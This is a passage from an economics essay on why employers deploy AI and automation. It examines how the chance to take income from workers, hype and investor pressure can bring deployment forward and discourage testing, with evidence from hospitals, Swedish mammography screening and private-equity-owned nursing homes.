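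*Robots or Workers?*, an earlier version of Leduc and Liu's work, uses this to help explain why American wages grew slowly after the Great Recession even when unemployment had become very low. The model also predicts a possible benefit to workers, because the option to automate makes it more worthwhile for a firm to create a position. Workers may therefore find more jobs on offer, though at lower pay.

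*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) looked for the effect in American survey data. Jobs that were easier to automate paid less, even where employers had not automated them, and the difference was larger in labor markets with more union activity. Experience also raised pay less in occupations that a machine might take over. The union result fits the worked example. A worker with a $10 rent can give up several dollars and still prefer to stay, while a worker without one would leave if pay were cut.

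This is plausible, but a measure of which jobs machines could do doesn't show what employers said in negotiations. Jobs that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, which would hold down their wages in the same way. A record of an employer's offers in a particular negotiation, before and after it got a quote for the machine, would be much more convincing.

These threats are a purer transfer than automation itself. If the worker accepts $24 because a $25 machine exists, the employer's whole gain comes from the worker and total output stays the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence suggests that this was not the main way workers lost rents, because their estimates based on people leaving high-rent jobs are roughly as large as their estimate based on wages. But the lowest estimate based on job moves is about 20 percent, little more than half of the 37 percent based on wages, so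 there could also have been a good deal of pay cutting within jobs.

### Unions, strikes and robots

High wages can prompt employers to automate even without labor conflict. Researchers have compared places and industries with different unions, labor laws and strike records to find out whether conflict adds to the effect.

Presidente attributes a bargaining advantage to workers in plants with large sunk costs. Economists call this "hold-up". Suppose the output is worth 100, the equipment costs 60, and workers can bargain for 30 percent of whatever is at stake. If the firm could walk away and recover the full cost of its equipment, only 40 would be at stake, and workers would get 12. If it could recover nothing, all 100 would be at stake, and workers would get 30. Robots don't bargain, so the firm has more reason to use them when it can't recover its equipment costs.

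Presidente tested this with data from 18 industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In industries where equipment is unusually hard to resell, stronger labor institutions were associated with 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots a year per thousand workers, which is large compared with the average of about 0.5. But the association was clearest for an index of workers' legal representation, weaker for constitutional rights and union coverage, and not significant for the share of workers who belonged to a union.

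Strikes are a more direct measure of conflict. Presidente found that between 1995 and 2013, robot use grew faster in countries and industries that had lost more time to strikes, or had them more often, before 1995. The strikes came before this growth, but they may not have caused it, because strike-prone industries may also have had more of the repetitive work that robots do well.

Some evidence fits the hold-up argument less well. Union coverage in Japan is well below 20 percent, but the country's car industry has about 100 robots per thousand workers, as many as in France, where coverage is nearly complete. Presidente cites a study by Filippo Belloc and colleagues which found that workplaces with stronger employee representation use more automation, but that the link is strongest where workers and managers cooperate. Managers there may be adopting robots with the workers' help rather than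 to escape them. A German study by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots displaced fewer workers in areas with more union members. Presidente admits that this is hard to reconcile with the hold-up argument, but thinks German labor relations may be unusual.

Strikes can also be a response to automation plans rather than their cause. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, describes how dockworkers shut down the port of Rotterdam for 24 hours in January 2016 to protest plans to automate it. After more strikes, they accepted the plans that July in return for job guarantees into 2020. Someone who knew only that the strikes came before the new machines might wrongly conclude that the port automated to punish the strikers.

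Robots may weaken unions too. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues found that robots reduced unionization in Europe, mostly by shifting jobs to less unionized industries. Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, finds that robots also reduced unionization in the United States between 2004 and 2014, but argues that this happened because robots make skilled workers more productive, so they give up more when they spend time on union activity. If robots reduce union membership, a simple comparison of unionization and robot use will tend to hide any effect strong unions have in attracting robots.

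Even the timing of job cuts can be misleading about an employer's motive. The economist Huetsch argues that unions make layoffs expensive, so firms that expect to automate start shrinking their workforce in advance, mainly by hiring fewer people, which hurts younger workers more than older ones. Because employment falls before the firm automates, it could look as if the firm attacked the union first and then looked for a way to replace the workers.

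Together, these studies support the claim that employers automate more where workers can demand more. They give much weaker support to the claim that employers automate in retaliation. The difference matters legally, though American law has not fully settled how. Courts have let employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay, but have not let them take back other strikers while refusing the most active union organizers. None of the cases discussed in OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation*, a labor-law blog article, squarely decides whether an employer may permanently automate strikers' work.

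### An experiment on managers

Studies of industries can't show what managers were thinking. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) examines this more directly, using a November 2025 online experiment on about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Each manager watched one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

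Managers who watched the video about displacement were less willing to adopt AI or argue for it than managers who saw the neutral video, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of them scored below the neutral group's average. If managers mainly wanted AI to get rid of people, the video should have made them more willing. Those who watched it also planned to employ fewer people, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not rejecting AI to protect jobs. The researchers suggest that the video may have made them more uncertain and cautious in general.

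The productivity video had no significant effect on average. More than 70 percent of the managers already had a positive view of AI, so they may have learned little new from it. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the video increased willingness to argue for the technology by about 0.2 standard deviations. Before watching anything, more than half of the managers expected AI to help their workers, and only 13 percent expected it mainly to replace them.

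This is evidence that wanting to replace one's own staff is not common among managers. But people were reporting what they would do, minutes after watching a video, and some may have been reluctant to tell researchers that job losses appealed to them. Most were also not owners or senior executives. A middle manager keeps none of the $5 an hour that the machine saves, has to give people the bad news, and may end up with a smaller team. Merritt and colleagues note that senior executives typically push for AI partly because they hope to lower labor costs.

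The displacement video also described job losses across the economy rather than savings for the manager's firm. A closer test of the rent model would offer executives two systems with the same price and performance, one replacing workers paid the going rate and the other replacing workers paid more. Researchers could then see how much worse the second system could become before executives stopped preferring it.

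## How the control motive brings deployment forward and discourages testing

An employer that replaces workers paid above the going rate can profit from a machine that otherwise wouldn't be worth buying. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes that the employer knows how well the machine works. Employers buying AI often don't know this, so they must also decide whether to test it before relying on it. The model doesn't cover that decision, but a simple rule and some invented numbers can extend its reasoning.

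An employer gains from deploying a system if

productivity gain + transfer gain > harm it must pay for.

The productivity gain is the value of extra output and saved resources, minus the price of the system. The harm includes refunds, repairs, lawsuits and lost customers, but not the trouble caused to customers who give up without complaining.

Suppose an automated phone line would cost a company $50,000 a year in lost customers. Without a transfer gain, the company needs a productivity gain of more than $50,000 a year to deploy it. If the line would also transfer $40,000 a year from workers to the company, a productivity gain of just over $10,000 is enough. If the technology's productivity gain grows by $10,000 a year, the transfer gain brings deployment forward by four years.

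### What a test is worth

Validation means testing whether a system works for its intended use, place and people before relying on it. Suppose an employer is considering a system that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one would gain the employer 60, and a bad one would cost it 100. For 25, the employer can buy a test that always reveals which it is.

With no transfer gain, deploying the system untested would lose 20 on average, so the employer wouldn't do it. Testing first lets the employer deploy the system only when it is good, which gains 30 on average. The test is therefore worth 30, and the employer buys it.

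Now suppose that deploying the system also transfers 60 from workers to the employer, whether the system is good or bad. The employer then gains 120 from a good system and loses only 40 from a bad one. Deploying it untested gains 40 on average, while testing first gains 60 before paying for the test. The test is now worth 20, less than its price, so the employer deploys without testing.

| Transfer gain | Average gain if untested | Average gain if tested, before the price of the test | Value of the test | Employer's choice |
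|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 30 | 30 | Test |
| 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 | Test |
| 40 | 20 | 50 | 30 | Test |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | Deploy untested |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 | Deploy untested |

A small transfer gain makes the test more valuable. Without any transfer gain, an employer that couldn't test the system would reject it. At a transfer gain of 20, the employer would be indifferent between rejecting the system and deploying it untested, and the test is most valuable at that point. Larger gains reduce what a bad system would cost the employer, so the test becomes less valuable, and above 50 it is no longer worth its price. The control motive therefore discourages testing only when the employer can take a lot of income from workers.

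When the transfer gain is 60, the employer gains only 5 by skipping the test, but its workers' average loss doubles from 30 to 60. Together, the employer and workers go from a gain of 5 to a loss of 20.

All this depends on the employer keeping the transfer gain even if the system fails. If it had to rehire everyone at their old pay, failure would cost the full 100. The test would then be worth 50, and the employer would buy it. The pay of workers rehired after a failed deployment is therefore important evidence.

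Winner's account of McCormick's molding machines resembles the cases at the bottom of the table. The company bought the machines largely untested, and the union was gone by the time the company stopped using them.

### Delay and the people who catch errors

Testing also takes time, during which workers keep their pay. Suppose the figures in the table cover a two-year contract and the test takes three months. The employer then loses an eighth of the benefit if the system turns out to be good. Before counting this delay, testing was better by 5, both with no transfer gain and with a transfer gain of 40. The delay costs 3.75 on average in the first case, so the employer still tests, but 6.25 in the second, so the employer skips the test.

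Employers can also learn about a system by using it. If the employer could recognize a bad system after three months and drop it, failure would cost about 12.5, and an employer with no transfer gain would have no reason to pay 25 for a test. Learning through use is sensible when failures show up quickly and the old staff are still there to take over. But an employer that wants the wage savings immediately has less reason to keep the old staff, who may be the ones who would have noticed the failures.

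Ford's experience shows how much veteran workers' knowledge can matter. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that the company added 350 veteran engineers over three years, partly to reprogram AI tools that weren't working well. The engineers also run weekly design reviews to find likely failures before a part reaches the factory. According to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, a Ford vice president said that many experienced engineers had left before the company preserved what they knew, which limited the AI's ability to catch problems early. In one year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's new-car quality survey.

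In a statement quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added the engineers "through internal promotions or new talent", although some headlines said it had rehired people whom AI had replaced. Some of the engineers had worked for Ford before and others came from suppliers. Ford still uses AI to inspect parts, with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants. The case is good evidence that AI tools can depend on experienced people, but it gives no sign that Ford wanted to weaken its engineers' position.

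Managers may not know how many errors their staff correct. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who says that companies often overlook work outside formal job descriptions. A management professor adds that employers spend too little time finding out where people add value. In the example, a manager who thought a bad system would cost 40 instead of 100 would value the test at only 20. That manager would skip the test even with no transfer gain, so an outside observer could not tell the mistake from a control motive.

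### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

Surveys suggest that many employers cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* describes a global report by Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan in which 60 percent of organizations had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. In the report, actual or planned cuts of this kind outnumber cuts resulting from AI already in use by thirty to one, which implies that only about 2 percent of organizations had made the latter.

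These employers did not necessarily think the technology was poor. In the same research, 45 percent of organizations said they were getting a great deal of value from AI, and another 45 percent said a moderate amount. They may have seen useful results in some tasks and assumed they would see them in the rest.

Other surveys find a similar gap between plans and readiness. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* cites research by the consultancy Mercer in which 99 percent of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. Only 32 percent of executives thought their organizations were good at combining people with AI.

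Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, reports that 80 percent of companies surveyed by the research firm Gartner had reduced their workforce, but that these cuts did not correlate with higher returns. This seems at first to support the idea that employers aren't cutting jobs for productivity, but it also fits poorly with the control motive, since cuts that moved a lot of income from workers to employers should have raised returns even if the AI was useless. The result may depend on whether companies counted wage savings as part of the return.

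There is also evidence that most employers want AI for reasons other than controlling labor. In a Goldman Sachs survey of its own bankers (Fortune, 2025), 47 percent said their clients used AI mainly to raise productivity and revenue, and only a fifth said clients used it mainly to cut costs. The bankers linked AI to layoffs at 11 percent of companies overall and 31 percent of those in technology, media and communications. Bankers may not know everything their clients intend, but clients have little reason to hide cost cutting from them.

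None of these surveys separates wages workers could have earned elsewhere from worker rents, so they can't show how much of the savings came from transfer gains.

### What the reversals show about motive

Some employers have reversed job cuts after AI performed worse than they expected. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, the bank withdrew the cuts the next month, admitted its assessment had been wrong, and apologized to the staff. The Finance Sector Union said calls had been increasing, and managers had offered overtime and asked team leaders to answer phones. The union accused the bank of "using AI as a cover for slashing secure jobs".

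The bank had said that the system reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Even if that figure was right, it comes to about 44 calls a week, or nine a day, for each of the 45 jobs. Unless the average call took most of an hour, the reduction would not have replaced 45 full-time workers. The bank may have expected other savings, but a careful assessment should have included a calculation like this.

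The union's charge is still hard to prove. The bank could have wanted cheaper labor, or it could have miscalculated. Forty-five jobs was also less than 2 percent of its 2,400 contact center staff, so any attempt to weaken the workforce would have been small. The reversal is clearer evidence about testing. The union took the dispute to a tribunal, and staff knew from their own work that the calls had not gone away, so the bank's decision was put to a check that the bank had not carried out itself.

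Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. By May 2025 it was recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). At that point Klarna had taken on only two new agents, in a pilot, and was still not replacing most employees who left. The company said in a statement that the pilot was "not a step back from automation" (quoted in Mousico, *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*).

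Klarna's use of AI in customer service looks more like a cost saving that went too far than an attempt to control labor. Siemiatkowski came close to saying that the company had accepted a worse system because it was cheap. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* points out that the earlier agents worked for outside contractors, and that hiring people directly may itself have saved money. Klarna therefore had no union of its own agents to break, and the contractors' staff probably earned little more than they could have elsewhere.

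These two reversals are well known, but employers often keep quiet about reversing cuts. Bussewitz says it is hard to know how common such reversals are. In research by the outplacement firm Careerminds, cited by HRD, nearly a third of employers had rehired for a quarter to half of the jobs they cut, and another 36 percent had rehired for more than half.

An employer that drops an AI system and rehires workers may still have deployed the system for control. Even with a transfer gain of 60, the employer in the example would lose 40 from a bad system, so it would drop the system once it learned the system was bad. The rehired workers' pay is better evidence of the motive. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester found 55 percent of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expected employers to reverse half of those cuts, but to fill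 the jobs with workers abroad or at lower wages.

If that happens, many employers will keep part of the transfer gain even though the technology failed, as the worked example assumes. But this is a forecast, and some workers may have more bargaining power when an employer needs them back. An executive at the testing company SHL told Bussewitz that people willing to return were asking for more money.

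### Hospitals that don't check their models

Hospitals offer better evidence on testing because they answer direct questions about it in a national survey. Many use predictive models, for example to estimate which patients are likely to get worse. A model trained on one hospital's patients can perform poorly on another's, so hospitals have good reason to test models on their own data.

Paige Nong and colleagues studied 2023 survey answers from 2,425 American hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65 percent of the hospitals used such tools. Of those, 61 percent had checked them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. The rest may still have done some testing, because *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same figures in the same survey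 when it counted hospitals that had checked all or most of their models.

By 2024 the shares had risen to 71 percent for accuracy and 57 percent for bias, and 58 percent of hospitals monitored models after deployment. But the share of hospitals that weren't sure who had built their models rose from 1 percent to 17 percent. A hospital that doesn't know who built a model will find it hard to judge whether the model suits its patients.

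Generative AI has spread even faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77 percent of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32 percent in 2024, when another 25 percent planned to adopt it within a year. They think this pace probably makes it harder to develop good governance. The most common use was software that drafts clinical notes from recordings of appointments, which mainly spares clinicians paperwork.

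The pattern of testing in hospitals fits a lack of capacity better than a motive to control labor. Hospitals tested their predictive AI models more if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger health system, or built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the researchers' explanations for the lack of testing, including cost, missing technical skills, weak financial incentives, and underestimating the possible harm.

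High testing costs can't fully explain why a hospital would skip the test, though. In the example, an employer that had no transfer gain and couldn't afford the test would not deploy the system. A hospital that deploys without testing must have some reason to expect a good result. It may trust the vendor, or it may not expect to pay for the harm if the model is wrong.

In a survey, hospitals were less likely to test models for billing or outpatient follow-up than models that predict risks for inpatients. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly regard administrative tools as low risk. The finding doesn't clearly show a control motive. Administrative tools save labor, but a billing model can also bring in more money from insurers, and the survey's "scheduling" category covers things like predicting missed appointments rather than assigning nurses to shifts.

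Huang and colleagues found that for-profit hospitals were 8.5 percentage points less likely than government hospitals to use predictive models, after adjusting for size and other characteristics. In the 2025 survey, for-profit hospitals had about four fewer uses for AI. This is only weak evidence against a control motive, because nonprofit hospitals may want a smaller wage bill just as much.

### A labor-saving system that researchers tested

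Sweden's breast screening program shows that people sometimes test labor-saving AI thoroughly. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women (HealthDay, 2026) to either this standard method or AI-supported reading.

The researchers checked safety before the trial was complete. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 under the standard method. The false positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. The difference in detection was not quite statistically significant, but there was no sign that more cancers were being missed with AI.

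*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, in a later analysis, detection was 29 percent higher with AI and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. In the full results, cancers that appeared between screenings, which the screening may have missed, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. That 12 percent difference could have been due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse.

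Radiologists are well paid, and licensing rules limit who can do their work, so a health service might have had a lot to gain by needing fewer of them. It tested anyway, though under unusually favorable circumstances. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* lists the funders as the Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centers and the government. In the worked example, even an employer with a transfer gain of 60 would test if somebody else paid, because the test is still worth 20 to it.

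The researchers also recommended the technology partly because of staff shortages, according to ecancer. If a clinic has too few radiologists, reading fewer scans frees them for other work at the same pay, so there may be little or no transfer gain. Missed cancers are also serious, and researchers can count them within a couple of years. One trial can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

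### Hype, investors and rivals

Employers with no interest in controlling workers may also deploy AI early and skip tests. If the manager in the example believed the system had an 80 percent chance of being good, deploying it untested would seem to gain 28 on average, while the test would again be worth only 20. Hype can therefore lead to the same decision as a transfer gain of 60.

Fear of competitors can also bring deployment forward. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64 percent of whom said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return. Such a company wants to avoid delay, whether or not it expects to save on wages.

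Investors can also give managers a reason to cut staff. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of AI investments and layoffs announced by American public companies over five years, which found that announcements of AI investment and AI-related job cuts rose together. Ma thinks managers who have spent heavily on AI are under pressure to show a return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to do so. Some companies cut jobs before investing, to free up money for AI.

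On average, share prices hardly moved when companies announced these layoffs, so managers who hoped to please investors were mostly disappointed, though they may not have known that beforehand. Ma also found that employees became more negative about AI after such announcements, and that negative views were associated with lower productivity. If the layoffs caused the decline, cutting jobs early can make the technology less useful.

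The timing and publicity of the cuts may help separate these motives. Investor pressure should matter most at listed companies and give them a reason to publicize job cuts, whereas a transfer gain is worth just as much to a private company that doesn't announce them. Hype and competition should also speed up the deployment of AI that doesn't affect anyone's pay, such as a fraud detector, but a transfer gain should not.

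### Early losses as an investment

An employer may also keep a disappointing system because it expects performance to improve. Productivity can fall while a company reorganizes around a new technology and later rise above its starting point. Economists call this the J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in government surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses from 2017 and 2021. Businesses whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity. A second method gave a loss of about 44 percent, but it concentrates on businesses whose adoption depended on having staff with AI skills, and the researchers don't consider that figure typical.

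Results improved later for many of the early adopters that survived. Younger plants with more AI use had about 2 percent higher growth in output per worker over the four years. Firms with more AI use also added jobs while manufacturing as a whole lost them, although job cuts followed adoption in the short run. An observer who saw only the early drop in productivity and employment might have suspected a control motive.

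At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked before. These practices are related to lean manufacturing, which relies partly on workers to deal with problems as they arise. The plants may therefore have lost some of their ability to catch errors, but the study has no data on individual workers to confirm this.

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used transcripts of investor calls to identify when listed companies around the world began using AI, and compared these adopters with similar companies that didn't. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, adopters' revenue growth fell by about 1.8 percentage points a year, but their employment growth did not change significantly. An attempt to take income from workers doesn't easily explain this result, unless the companies also cut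 pay, which the study doesn't measure.

After ChatGPT's release, employment grew 0.7 points more slowly at companies that adopted AI than at similar companies. Revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points faster, though this result was only marginally significant. Revenue per employee would rise whether the adopters were using AI to do the same work with fewer people, which is an ordinary capability motive, or removing expensive workers.

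An employer that treats early losses as an investment needs output to improve eventually, so it should measure performance and train its staff. An employer with a large enough transfer gain can profit even if the system never improves. Records of what a company measured after deployment would therefore help show which kind of employer it is.

Nobody appears to have tested the central prediction directly. A good test would compare similar AI systems that would cause similar harm if they failed but replace workers with different rents. It would also have to allow for testing to rise with the transfer gain when the gain is small and fall when it is large, because a study that looked only for a steady decline could miss both. The American hospital survey already records which models hospitals check. It would be much more useful for this purpose if it also recorded whose work each model was meant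 to replace and what those workers earned.

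## Why quality in care can fall without being noticed

An employer deciding whether to deploy a system counts only the harm it expects to pay for. A carmaker pays for much of the harm from faulty cars, because buyers send them back. In care, the people harmed are often too ill to complain, and somebody else usually pays for the service. An employer can therefore profit from a worse service even if workers lose nothing.

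### How far care services use AI

The federal office for health technology, ASTP (2025), found that 71 percent of American hospitals used predictive models in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Generative AI had reached 77 percent of hospitals by 2025, according to a survey analysis by Richwine and colleagues. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, 86 percent of hospitals that belong to a larger system used predictive models in 2024, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals. The share of hospitals using predictive models for scheduling rose by 16 percentage points in a year.

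More than 80 percent of the 1,692 physicians in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) said they used AI at work, mostly to write or summarize documents. Daily use among nurses has doubled to 32 percent (Twenter, *Nurses' daily AI use doubles*, 2026). Nurses use it mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks. Most of these uses change the paperwork around care more than the care itself.

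Separate figures on AI use in home care, elder care and mental health are hard to find. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts Census Bureau data in which 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. But that category includes hospitals, therapists, nursing homes and child care centers, so the average is a poor guide to AI use in any one of them.

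Care is expensive mainly because people have to provide it in person. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) reports that nursing staff account for about half of operating costs in American nursing homes. Profit margins are often only 1 or 2 percent. Suppose a home takes in $100 and spends $98, including $49 on nursing. Cutting the nursing bill by 4 percent saves almost $2, which nearly doubles the profit.

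Nursing assistants, who do most of the hands-on work, earned roughly $14 an hour in the data that Gupta and colleagues used. An owner can't take much income from workers who earn little more than their next job would pay, so most of the savings have to come from using fewer hours of labor. If fewer hours mean worse care, part of the owner's profit comes at patients' expense. In the accounts, that profit looks the same as a transfer gain, which comes at workers' expense.

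### Quality that a contract cannot specify

A contract can require a nursing home to bathe residents twice a week, and an inspector can check the log, but a contract can't usefully require staff to be patient. Patience is an example of what economists call non-contractible quality, which matters to the person served but which nobody can specify and enforce in a contract.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled what happens when a provider can save money by lowering this kind of quality. The provider puts an amount of effort, e, into cutting costs. The effort saves c(e) but makes the service worth b(e) less to the people who use it. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the provider should stop when

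c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

Here c′ and b′ are the extra saving and the extra loss of quality from one more unit of effort, which itself costs 1. But a provider that keeps the savings and receives the same price whatever the quality has no reason to count b. It carries on until

c′(e) = 1,

which is always too far. Some invented figures show how much difference this can make. Let c(e) be 24√e and b(e) be e.

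| | Effort | Cost saved | Quality lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for everyone together | 36 | 144 | 36 | 72 |
| Provider keeps the savings | 144 | 288 | 144 | 0 |
| Public employee needs approval | 16 | 96 | 16 | 64 |

The provider that keeps the savings gains 144 after paying for its effort, and the people it serves lose 144. The public employee in the last row needs the government's permission for any change and gets only half the benefit, and so cuts costs too little.

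A public employee also has little incentive to improve the service, and even less if the government could easily replace them. A private contractor can negotiate a higher price for an improvement. Hart and colleagues therefore find that private provision always costs less but may be better or worse in quality. Their paper is about whether governments should contract out services such as prisons, but the same reasoning applies to a care company that receives a fixed fee.

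Competition would solve the problem if customers could judge quality and switch providers. Hart and colleagues think it plausible that customers can do this with schools, but probably not with health care.

AI gives providers new ways to cut costs without breaking a contract. Suppose an insurer requires a clinic to phone patients within two days of their discharge from the hospital. An automated caller can do that every time for much less than a nurse would cost, and the call meets the requirement whether or not the caller can recognize that a patient is short of breath.

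### Work that nobody measures

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a multitask model in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, which can make the work worse overall.

A home-care worker might spend 24 minutes of a 30-minute visit washing the patient and making lunch. In the other six, the worker chats with the patient, and sometimes notices that yesterday's lunch is still in the fridge or that the patient has become confused. The agency's software records how long each visit lasts, but not what the worker notices.

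The agency now offers a $1 bonus for each visit that lasts no more than 24 minutes, and the worker uses the saved time for other patients. Suppose the worker cares about the patient enough to give up 50 cents to stay past 24 minutes, but not a dollar. The worker stayed before the bonus was introduced but now leaves in time to earn it.

At $20 an hour, six minutes of work costs $2, so the agency gains $1 per visit after paying the bonus. If those six minutes reveal a serious decline once in every 500 visits, and catching it early avoids a $5,000 hospital stay, they are worth $10 a visit to whoever pays the hospital, besides their value to the patient. Hart and colleagues exclude cases like this from their model, where the harm from a cut exceeds the savings, although they say such cases would be easy to include.

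The agency's records would show an improvement because its workers complete every listed task in less time. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better paying a flat wage than rewarding only what it can measure. A flat wage works here because the worker is willing to do some of the unmeasured work anyway.

The alternative is to measure more. AI could help, for instance by detecting that a patient is getting up more often at night. The employer would see more of what matters, but the monitoring could also draw attention away from whatever the sensor misses.

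Some owners of American nursing homes changed their staffing in response to a rating system. In December 2008 the government began rating homes from one to five stars. The staffing score gave extra weight to registered nurses, who have the most training, but counted licensed practical nurses, who have less training, the same as cheaper nursing assistants. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* (Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, 2026) compared homes owned by private equity firms with similar homes under other owners. After the ratings began, the private equity homes increased registered nursing by about 17 percent and cut practical nursing by about 5 percent, relative to the others.

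The private equity homes did more than game the ratings. They also increased their total spending on staff, by about $45,000 more at a typical home than comparable homes did, and improved more on inspections, though inspections were themselves part of the rating. A good measure can improve care, but the ratings don't show what happened to the parts of care they left out.

### Who could notice a decline

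Patients see more of their care than anyone else does, but many can't act on what they see. *Private equity ownership and nursing home quality* (Huang and Bowblis, 2018) cites figures showing that about two thirds of American nursing home residents have moderate or severe cognitive impairment. These residents may struggle to tell their families what is wrong. Even residents who know they are getting poor care find it hard to move to another home. A home can therefore attract residents by promising good care and provide less once they have moved in.

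Families see only what happens during their visits. They could check public ratings before choosing a home, but Gupta and colleagues cite studies finding that demand barely responds to these ratings. People tend to go to the nearest home instead. The ratings site also omits some ownership information that families may want, according to Penn LDI's *Nursing Home Closures Held Steady Despite the Pandemic But Rural Access Worsened*.

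Patients and families may not know that there is a new system to watch. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which nearly half of American adults didn't know whether anyone had used AI in their care. A patient whose nurse seems rushed has no way to connect this with scheduling software.

The government provides about three quarters of American nursing homes' revenue, so it has a strong interest in the quality of care. But Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, and Medicaid, the one for people with low incomes, pay a set daily amount regardless of quality. Officials mostly see bills, inspection reports and assessments that the homes fill in themselves.

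Staff are often the only people present when care gets worse, and they may know enough to compare this month's care with last year's. But an employer that uses AI to reduce their hours also reduces the number of people who could report a problem, and those who remain may worry about losing hours next.

### Private equity and nursing home deaths

Owners can make care worse by cutting labor costs, even without AI. Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit within several years. This gives them a strong incentive to cut costs quickly.

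Gupta and colleagues studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. They used records of 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays, most of whom were recovering after a hospital visit. In a simple comparison, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 percent, after a purchase.

But the purchased homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, so their death rates should have fallen. To correct for this, the researchers used the distance from each patient's home to the nearest nursing homes. People who live closer to a private equity home are more likely to go there, and that distance has little to do with how ill they are. This method showed an increase in the death rate of about 2 percentage points, or 11 percent, which implies about 22,500 additional deaths over 12 years.

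Hardly anyone could have noticed the increase in deaths at a single home. About one in six of these patients died even in normal circumstances, so a home with 180 of them a year would expect 30 deaths. Chance alone could easily move that number up or down by five, while the increase would add three or four. The official ratings fell slightly after purchases, but admissions rose by 3.3 percent.

The purchased homes cut the hours of nursing assistants and practical nurses by about 3 percent per patient and raised those of registered nurses by about 10 percent. Deaths rose by about 14 percent among lower-risk patients and 8 percent among higher-risk patients. This fits a loss of everyday attention, such as help getting to the toilet, rather than worse medical treatment.

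Labor savings probably explain only a small part of the deaths, however, so it would be wrong to treat the 11 percent as their effect. Gupta and colleagues calculate from earlier research that the cut in front-line hours would raise mortality by about a quarter of a percentage point, an eighth of their main estimate. The new owners made other changes too. Interest payments more than tripled, and payments to lease buildings rose by about 77 percent, because owners often sell a home's property and have the home pay rent on it. Homes also kept some patients longer, which brought in more Medicare money.

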